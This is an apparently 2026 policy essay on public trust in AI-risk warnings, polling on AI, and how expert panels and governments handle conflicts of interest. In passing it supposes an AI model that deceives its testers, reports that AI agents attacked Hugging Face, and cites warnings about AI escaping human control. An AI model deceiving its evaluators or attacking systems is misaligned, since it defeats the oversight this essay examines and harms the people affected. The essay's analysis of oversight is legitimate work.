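People in these polls trust scientists much more than companies, but the size of the gap depends on which answers are counted. In the AP-NORC figures, 84% were at least "moderately likely" to accept the information from scientists, and 57% from businesses. Without the "moderately likely" answers, the figure for scientists fell from 63% in 2020 to 49% in 2026.

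Many people want the government to restrain AI but doubt that it will. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* describes polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society. In that polling, 84% of British respondents feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

The way pollsters recruit people also affects how reliable their results are. Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and left out every poll that used a panel anyone can join. He cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. The CBS News figures come from YouGov, which recruits its panel from volunteers, so they deserve more caution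 than the Pew figures.

Coxon doesn't fit any of the groups in the table, since he was neither a company leader nor an academic when he spoke out. The nearest comparison comes from health. SSRS's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders* (2026) reports that, in a February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults, people were significantly more confident in the career scientists at federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. Americans may make a similar distinction between an AI developer's researchers and its chief executive. But the comparison is limited because civil servants don't own shares in their agencies.

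### Distrusting the speaker but sharing the fear

People who distrust AI companies do not necessarily dismiss warnings from company staff. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". These views are consistent, because people who think a company is reckless have one more reason to fear what it builds. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

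The 73% figure doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is. Roser takes it to show that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival, but someone can be "somewhat concerned" about an outcome she considers very unlikely. In October 2026, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults asked how high the risk was. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

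The public also does not seem to have taken its fears directly from the insiders. Most of the warnings in September 2026 were about AI escaping human control, but 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

General opinion of AI also barely moved that autumn. Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Between those polls, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Coxon resigned. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which is small enough to be chance. Yet 69% said they had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown. The warnings may have had more effect on views about extinction, which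 these questions didn't measure.

### AI scientists and climate scientists

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center measures public perceptions of scientists on five factors: whether they seem credible, prudent, unbiased and willing to correct their errors, and whether their work benefits people. Prudence and benefit overlap with goodwill, and the other three are mostly about competence and honesty. These perceptions predict whether people support more funding for science, according to the center's *Annenberg Survey Finds Public Perceptions of Scientists' Credibility Slips*.

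*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares AI scientists with climate scientists and with scientists in general on the five factors. Americans rated AI scientists lowest. The difference came from prudence, specifically the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. Familiarity didn't help much, since the ratings did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025 (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*).

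An important limitation of the comparison is the wording of the early surveys, which Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) gives as "scientists working on artificial intelligence". That phrase covers engineers who train models, safety researchers who test them and professors who criticise both. A respondent who thinks AI scientists are careless may be thinking only of the engineers, and a safety researcher would probably agree.

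People who trust science more are only slightly less likely to see AI as risky, but much more likely to expect benefits from it. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and grouped them by how much authority they give to science. In the group that gave it the least, 52.9% thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, and 18.0% thought it would be mostly or very beneficial. In the group that gave it the most, the figures were 48.4% and 36.6%.

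### The same message from different speakers

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss ran the classic experiment on source credibility in 1951, which *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) credits with laying the groundwork for research on the subject. Students read identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether an atomic submarine could be built at the time, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across the topics, the net share of readers who moved toward the article's position was about 23% for trusted sources and less than 9% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Readers seemed to remember the argument and forget who had made it, though later researchers found this effect only under some conditions.

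A speaker can also gain credibility by arguing against his own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued that the courts should have less power. When he argued that they should have more, he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor. An AI researcher who asks for limits on her own industry may gain credibility in the same way, but only among listeners who think the limits would hurt her interests. Those who see the warning as advertising will think she is serving her own interests, like the criminal who argued for weaker courts.

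The studies of AI risk described earlier can't isolate the speaker's effect. The four texts in Field's experiment differed in their arguments as well as their authors. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate in their Harvard audience reached 70% after the event and that 96% then agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. But everyone there heard the same speaker, so the results don't show how they would have responded to a scientist who wasn't promoting a book.

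A better test would give a random sample the same warning, attributed to a current employee for one group, a former employee for another and a university scientist for a third. Half of each group would also learn what shares the speaker owned. The researchers should ask everyone again a month later, since Hovland and Weiss's result would have looked very different without their second measurement.

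### Telling people that experts agree

The closest evidence on how the public responds to expert agreement comes from climate and health. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This raised participants' estimates of the agreement by almost half a standard deviation, but it raised their own belief in climate change by less than a tenth of a standard deviation and did not directly increase their support for public action.

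Bartoš and colleagues (2022) found a more lasting effect in the Czech Republic. They surveyed 9,650 doctors, 90% of whom trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, whereas the public's most common guess was 50%. The researchers then told a randomly chosen part of a sample of 2,101 people the true figure. Over the following nine months, vaccination was about four percentage points higher in that group. Anyone persuaded by the doctors' agreement could act on it at once.

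AI risk lacks at least the first of these conditions. Surveys of AI researchers show wide disagreement about extinction, so nobody could honestly claim a consensus that it is likely or that it is impossible. A truthful message would have to be narrower, for example that about three-quarters of the researchers who answered the latest AI Impacts survey gave at least a 1% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

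Even when experts really do agree, the public may not trust their conclusions. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* points out that about 88% of scientists in one survey considered genetically modified food safe, while in 2014 only 37% of Americans did. According to the article, this is because people also judge the companies that sell a technology and the officials who regulate it.

### Looking for a reliable narrator

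*The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, published by the political news site Talking Points Memo, describes how the site's founder, Josh Marshall, tried to decide whom to believe. In October 2026 he had written a sceptical post about the "existential risk" panic, and a friend objected that strange people can still be right about a danger. The friend sent him a RAND report on AI. Marshall says he found its recommendations sensible, but when he checked the footnotes, most of them led back to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Toby Ord, the philosopher William MacAskill, and institutes close to them.

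Marshall already distrusted these writers, calling their values questionable and their thinking sloppy. He concluded that he had no reliable narrators and that his own analysis was therefore very incomplete.

Checking the footnotes was a good idea and took no technical knowledge. It applied Goldman's question about whether a second expert adds anything to the first. If RAND took its central assumptions from Bostrom, its reputation adds little support for them. But counting citations alone can't show this, because a report may cite Bostrom only for a definition, or cite him and then test his claim. Marshall would have needed to find the steps in the argument that depend on these writers and check whether those steps had other support.

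He also argues that public institutions should have a say in AI, for the same reason that governments don't let weapons makers experiment without oversight. He could accept this without deciding whom to trust. Others can too, whether they put the chance of extinction at 20% or at one in a million, though they would still need experts to tell them how strict the rules should be.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *Prophecy*, a book about prediction and power, thinks people should stop deferring to forecasts of this kind. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses rather than facts and that wishes influence them. She compares nine forecasters, who in 2023 put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, with the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%. She concludes that "we are clueless" and warns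 that frightened people may hand power to whoever promises to keep them safe.

Véliz is right that such different numbers can't all be reliable, even allowing for their different dates and outcomes. But cluelessness about the danger doesn't mean it is small, and Véliz is not entirely consistent in claiming cluelessness, since she thinks the lower estimate is probably closer to the truth. Her warning about fear is a good reason to check who gains power from a safety law, and equally a reason to scrutinize people who promise that everything will be fine if governments leave AI alone.

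The newspaper column also shows why the search is so hard for an ordinary reader. It opens by putting the chance that AI will kill everyone by the next World Cup, in 2030, at more than 10%. This seems to combine Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate with Coxon's end-of-decade deadline. A reader who finds the forecast absurd may be rejecting a claim that neither man made.

### Party loyalty and false alarms

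Americans often judge a source's goodwill by its politics. AP-NORC found that the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in federal agencies for information about the government fell by 30 points between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share among Republicans rose by 22 points. Yet only 12% of respondents said they would be very likely to consider information factual because it came from someone they agreed with politically. People may not notice how much politics affects their trust, or may not want to admit it.

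Walter and colleagues found that politics predicted views of AI scientists less well than views of climate scientists. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* still found that opinions on AI did not closely follow party.

There are signs that this could change. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In the October poll, 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Pew Research Center's survey, 65% of Republicans had confidence in scientists in general, compared with 90% of Democrats, so Republicans may give less weight to a professor's warning.

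An experiment on climate change suggests that some politicians might persuade the public better than scientists do. Benegal and Scruggs (2018) gave Americans a news article that corrected misinformation and attributed the correction to scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. The Republicans, who were speaking against their party's usual position, were the most persuasive. On AI, Trump's ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both called for federal action, so voters on each side can hear warnings about AI from someone they already like.

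Failed predictions can also damage trust in other people's warnings. The best evidence comes from a study of American tornado warnings by Simmons and Sutter (2009). Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the earlier warnings had been false, apparently because people had learned to ignore them. A typical increase in the false-alarm rate (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

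Coxon has said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If that doesn't happen, many people will probably take other AI warnings less seriously, including those from researchers who never gave a date. Sceptics run the same risk, since those who said that language models would soon stop improving have already been wrong several times. Even a forecaster who gave disaster just a 10% chance may lose credibility, because most of the public will hear only that she warned and nothing happened.

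### More trust or better-placed trust

Quinnipiac's commentators say the industry needs to give people a reason to welcome AI, and Roser says it must take the public's worries more seriously to earn trust. Both are good advice for a company, but companies and campaigners can become more popular without becoming more reliable.

Suppose 100 people speak publicly about AI risk, 50 of them reliable and 50 not, and a listener trusts 30 from each group. If all the speakers take media training, she might come to trust 45 from each group. She then trusts 90 speakers instead of 60, but half of them are still unreliable. If she instead sees how each speaker's past forecasts turned out, she might trust 45 of the reliable speakers and 10 of the unreliable ones. She then trusts 55 speakers, fewer than before, but 82% of them are reliable.

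Many people say they want information that would help them decide which claims to believe. In the AP-NORC survey, 71% said it was very or extremely important that a source explain how it gathered its information. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. An independent test lets people believe a true claim about a model without first deciding whether the company that built it is honest.

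Polls that measure how much people trust these groups can't show whether the trust is well placed. A pollster could test this by describing several real forecasters, some with good records on AI and some with bad ones, and asking people whom they would believe. If the answers depended more on party or fame than on accuracy, a rise in trust would not be an improvement.

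## How do governments decide which experts to believe?

Governments have better ways to judge expert claims than checking footnotes, which is how Josh Marshall tried to judge a RAND report. They can hire specialists, appoint a panel, call witnesses or make companies report on themselves. Each method brings in different people with different interests.

Hiring gives a government the most control over its experts, since it can make an official sell her shares and dismiss her if she hides them. But the government can only choose among the people who apply. Few people have tested the most capable AI models, and most of them learned how at an AI developer or in the AI safety community, where employers and funders had already selected them. Government salaries also put off many of those who don't care strongly about the subject.

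Panel members serve part-time and keep their other work, so a panel can include people who would never take a government job. But they also keep the interests that come with that work. If anyone may apply, the panel's membership depends on who volunteers, as a survey's sample does. Having governments nominate the members reduces the effect of self-selection but gives politics more influence.

Legislators choose witnesses partly for the testimony they expect to hear. A witness may own shares in the company under discussion, but committee members can ask her about those shares in public, and lying to Congress is a crime.

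When a government relies on a company's own reports, the company, not the government, decides who runs the tests and who writes them up. All of those people have an interest in the result. They may also be the only people who have used the model.

### The climate panel's test

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments, is a useful benchmark because it has had a formal conflict-of-interest policy since 2011. The current version (IPCC, 2024) defines a conflict of interest as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. It distinguishes this from bias, meaning a strongly held point of view. Someone who firmly believes something but doesn't stand to gain from it personally has no conflict under this policy.

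The IPCC deals with bias by putting people with different views on the same team. A person with a conflict of interest has to resolve it, for example by selling shares or staying out of the relevant decisions, or leave. A committee can make an exception only for an author whose contribution is unique and whose conflict it thinks is manageable, and it must publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

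By this test, a philosopher who expects extinction and a professor who finds the idea absurd are both biased, but a panel could include them. An Anthropic engineer would have a conflict of interest, and so would Jacob Coxon if he joined a panel whose findings could affect the value of his OpenAI shares.

The policy counts a pending job application as a current interest, but not the possibility of applying later. This gap matters more for AI than for climate science. An official who tests a developer's models and hopes to work there next year would not have to declare that hope.

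The IPCC also keeps its disclosure forms confidential, so outsiders have to trust the reviewers. The IPCC (2018) reports that in 2013 its committee reviewed all 45 forms from members of its governing bureaus and found no conflict. Some committee members had earlier worried that the forms contained too little information, so this finding is only modestly reassuring.

### How the AI panels choose and check their members

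Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research for governments. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Countries that attended the 2023 Bletchley Park summit nominate an advisory panel, but the chair appoints the writers and has the last word on the text. Governments had different ideas of a suitable expert. Among the nominees listed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Canada's was its chief science adviser and Brazil's was a professor from an institute of mathematics and computer science.

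The rules call for openness about contributors' interests, but they don't specify who checks those interests or what would disqualify someone. They also call for a breadth of views. Bengio has signed warnings about extinction, which the IPCC would treat as a bias for other members to balance. In this case, though, Bengio is the chair and chooses the writers who would have to balance him.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members for three years. Candidates must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality. The resolution doesn't specify who will judge these disclosures or whether the public will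 see them.

It also doesn't exclude company staff. In an article for the UN's information centre in Washington, Minkara describes members from universities, government and the private sector. No more than two members may share an affiliation, but five AI developers with two members each could still hold ten of the 40 seats.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments adopted a vague resolution on the panel because they couldn't agree on detailed principles. The IPCC's member states, by contrast, jointly decide its conflict-of-interest rules. After the UN panel's first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel still hadn't explained how it secures its independence. Concerns about conflicts of interest extend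 beyond companies to governments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated.

The European Union's scientific panel, which helps enforce the AI Act, has the strictest rules on employment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for AI providers, as employees or contractors, throughout their two-year term. Members declare their own interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The AI Act also forbids members from taking instructions from anyone. The Commission has appointed 60 experts, the maximum allowed, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

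Even these rules don't guarantee that members are independent. Members must declare shares that could compromise their independence, but the rules don't expressly ban them from holding such shares. An engineer could also join the panel the day after leaving an AI developer.

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers most groups of outsiders who advise the president or federal agencies. Its current text, *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022) in the U.S. Code, requires a committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Neither special interests nor the official who appoints the members may inappropriately influence the committee's advice. Meetings and records are normally open, so the public can follow a committee's reasoning more easily than it can find out what the members own.

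ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* explains that the Act contains no conflict-of-interest rules for committee members. A separate criminal law covers members who count as "special government employees", but not those whom an agency appoints to represent an interest group. In 2004 the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that some agencies had appointed experts as "representatives" of their own fields. A machine-learning specialist appointed this way could avoid a conflict review even if she worked for an AI developer.

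The balance requirement is also hard to enforce. Walters explains in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* that courts generally refuse to rule on it or defer heavily to the agency, because they find no clear standard in the law. For example, five executives who disagree about open-weight models represent several points of view, even though they all come from the industry.

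| Body | Who appoints | Can developers' staff serve? | Declarations of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (the equivalent for climate) | Its bureaus choose authors | Only if they resolve the conflict, or by a published exception | Compulsory, reviewed, confidential |
| International AI Safety Report, first edition | The chair appoints writers; governments nominate advisers | The rules don't exclude them | Openness required, but no stated procedure |
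| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Yes, up to two from each company | Compulsory; no stated rule on publication |
| EU panel | European Commission, after an open call | No | Compulsory and public |
| US advisory committees | The president, an agency or Congress | Yes, if the committee is balanced | No rule in the Act itself |

The EU's rules do the most to exclude experts with current conflicts of interest and to let the public check for other conflicts. The IPCC has clearer instructions for handling a conflict once it finds one. The UN could adopt both approaches without a new resolution by publishing its experts' disclosures and saying who reviews them.

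### Disputes over who got the job

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported objections to hiring Paul Christiano at the new US AI Safety Institute. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency known for careful measurement. According to anonymous sources, employees feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and some had threatened to resign. It is unclear from these anonymous accounts how many employees shared this concern.

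Christiano got the job. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion* gives the government's account of his qualifications. He had a doctorate in computer science, had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended, and had started a project to test developers' models from outside, which became part of METR. It would have been hard to find a candidate with as much relevant experience and no connection to the AI safety community.

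The reported complaint was mainly about his beliefs, which the IPCC would define as bias rather than a conflict of interest. The IPCC would have responded by hiring people with other views to work alongside him. That works less well for a senior official than for a panel member, because the official may decide what the others work on.

Leaders of the House science committee, from both parties, had already questioned how the institute chose its research partners. In December 2023 they wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They worried that NIST would award the money without open competition, and that much of the research in this field mainly cited other work from the field and had not faced enough criticism from other experts. Politico connected the letter to a planned partnership with RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that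 year. The grants don't show that RAND's research was poor, but an open competition would have let other groups apply and outside reviewers compare their proposals.

Britain faced the same problem when it set up the task force that became its AI Safety Institute. The chairman, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, and the government said he would give up his personal stakes in companies building AI models. The institute then recruited senior staff from AI developers, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. Irving later became one of the harsher critics of the companies' plans for pacing, so former employees of AI developers don't necessarily protect the industry.

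Collin Burns became director of the US centre in April 2026 and lost the job within days, apparently because of his connection with Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was removed after the White House realised he had worked for the company. The IPCC doesn't treat a past job as a conflict if the interest has truly ended, so the important question would have been whether Burns still had shares or other ties. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, which makes it hard to tell whether he was removed over concern about his independence or out of political hostility.

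His successor, Chris Fall, had run science programmes at the Department of Energy and had no such problem. He left after three months, and the government didn't explain why.

### The same warnings in Washington, Beijing and Brussels

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 gave several governments the same warning in the same week. President Trump told reporters he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026) reports that he was worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026) quotes him as saying "we'll always have something to stop them".

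His administration was less united than this suggests. A senior industry source told the newspaper that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried, while most of the administration wanted to accelerate AI development. This account comes from one unnamed person in an industry with a stake in the outcome.

In Congress, members of both parties used the warning to argue for new rules. The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* reports that Democratic senator Mark Kelly said Washington needed to wake up, while Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. Republican senator Ted Cruz said he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it highly concerning. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could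 Cause Extinction* adds that the thread reminded Cruz of a podcast on which he asked Elon Musk for the odds that AI destroys humanity, and Musk said 10% to 20%.

Cruz could have learned more from testimony than from the thread and the podcast if he had called both men before a committee, alongside a sceptic, and asked what their estimates were based on. A private briefing like the one Bernie Sanders proposed can let insiders speak more freely, but outsiders can't check what the senators heard. Open hearings let outsiders check, but they can still leave out one side, as a 2023 Senate hearing did.

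The European Commission called for global rules on AI, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). This would make sense if the Commission shares the researchers' fears, but it also fits its interests. The EU already has an AI law, and its companies would find it easier to compete if others had to follow similar rules.

Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, on 14 September. According to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, he was asked about calls from Dario Amodei, Musk and others for a slowdown, and about Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. He was not responding to Coxon. BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) also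 presents his remarks as an objection to Amodei's call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities.

The next day Guo himself called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Chinese authorities had just published a new version of their AI safety framework. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Beijing therefore accepted at least part of the warning but rejected a remedy that would have kept China behind.

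The Trump administration's earlier behaviour suggests that expertise made some difference, even though all of these positions suited the governments that took them. In the spring, after Anthropic announced a model that could break into very secure computer systems, the administration showed interest in discussing safeguards with China. In June it blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. It acted on a model's existing abilities, though it dismissed a forecast of what later models might do.

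This difference has two plausible explanations. A demonstration is better evidence than a forecast, and a hacking tool threatens American security directly, whereas slowing down could threaten the American lead. The June episode doesn't show which mattered more, because the government was also quarrelling with Anthropic. A better test would be whether the administration acts on a well-documented danger that the United States could reduce only by giving up some of its lead. If it did, expertise would have outweighed strategic interest.

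By November, Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He had announced his own conclusion two months earlier, so he may just want experts to endorse it. The council's choice of witnesses, and whether it publishes findings that embarrass the White House, will show how seriously to take the report.

### People with access are seldom independent

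Someone who can examine an unreleased model usually works for its developer or needs the developer's permission. Someone who needs neither usually has to wait for the public release. A simple calculation shows why independence alone doesn't solve this. Suppose a new model has begun to deceive its testers. An employee has a 90% chance of noticing, but only a 30% chance of being free to tell the government. A university professor has a 30% chance of noticing from the outside and a 90% chance of being free to speak. (These figures are invented.) In either case the government has the same chance of hearing about the problem from that person:

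$$0.9\times 0.3=0.3\times 0.9=27\%$$

If the professor became completely free to speak, the chance would rise only to 30%. If he had the employee's access, or if she had his freedom to speak, it would rise to 81%. The most useful reforms therefore either give independent people access or protect people who already have it.

METR's evaluators have employee-level access at Anthropic, which should greatly improve the chance that someone from outside the company notices a problem. Whether they can report it depends on their contract, who pays them and whether the company can end their access. A company that invites its own evaluators can also choose ones it expects to like.

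Some of METR's staff also come from the companies it examines. The Indian Express reports that Josh Engels joined METR from Google DeepMind and Joe Benton from Anthropic. Their experience helps them know where to look, and both have publicly criticised the industry. METR could address doubts about their independence by publishing its rules on staff owning shares in AI developers and temporarily barring recruits from evaluating their former employers. A law could also let evaluators report a serious danger to a regulator without the company's approval.

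A government laboratory that tests AI doesn't depend on developers for money, but it needs enough public funding. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Anthropic raised more than 8,000 times the American centre's annual funding when it sold shares in November.

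The centre is also an example of a laboratory that is free of companies but still not independent. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften unwelcome findings. Others think a closer link to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, so a law requiring the centre to publish its results, with secrets removed, and giving its director a fixed term would be more useful than a larger budget alone.

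Senator Amy Klobuchar wants a law requiring companies to work with government experts to test their models. Her proposal would help only if those experts had the equipment to run the tests and could publish results that the company or the White House disliked.

A member of the EU panel, with the support of at least a third of its 60 experts, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand information from a developer. This could let people who have never worked for the company see its internal evidence. But the AI Office can refuse, for example if it thinks the request is unnecessary or fears that the data would leak, so officials still decide how much the independent experts can see.

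Experts disagree so widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction that a report giving a single estimate would mislead its readers. The International AI Safety Report's rules let members of its advisory panel record differing views in footnotes or an appendix. The rules don't explicitly give the same option to the report's writers, who may know the technical evidence better.

Publishing dissent can also mislead. If 29 members agree and one objects, a minister who reads one paragraph from each side may think the panel was evenly split. The panel should report how many members held each view and which step in the argument they disagreed on. Even then, the report can't include the opinions of people nobody nominated.

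Witnesses and panel members, whether they are safety researchers living on a donor's grants or chip company executives, should have to declare their shares, employers, grants and any restrictions on what they may say. Mandatory disclosure would be cheap, and it would have prevented some of the argument about Coxon. But in the experiment with the jar of coins, volunteers who learned of an adviser's conflict didn't discount his advice enough. Someone with the power to exclude people therefore needs to read the declarations before the experts give their advice.

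Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave a panel without much of the available knowledge. The IPCC's exception for unique contributors is a reasonable compromise, because it makes the panel explain in public why it needs a particular person. But a panel on the newest AI models might need that exception for many of its members, and the explanations could become a formality. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group, and a separate council through which companies could advise. Experts from industry could then explain what the models do, but they couldn't outvote the other members on how to interpret it.
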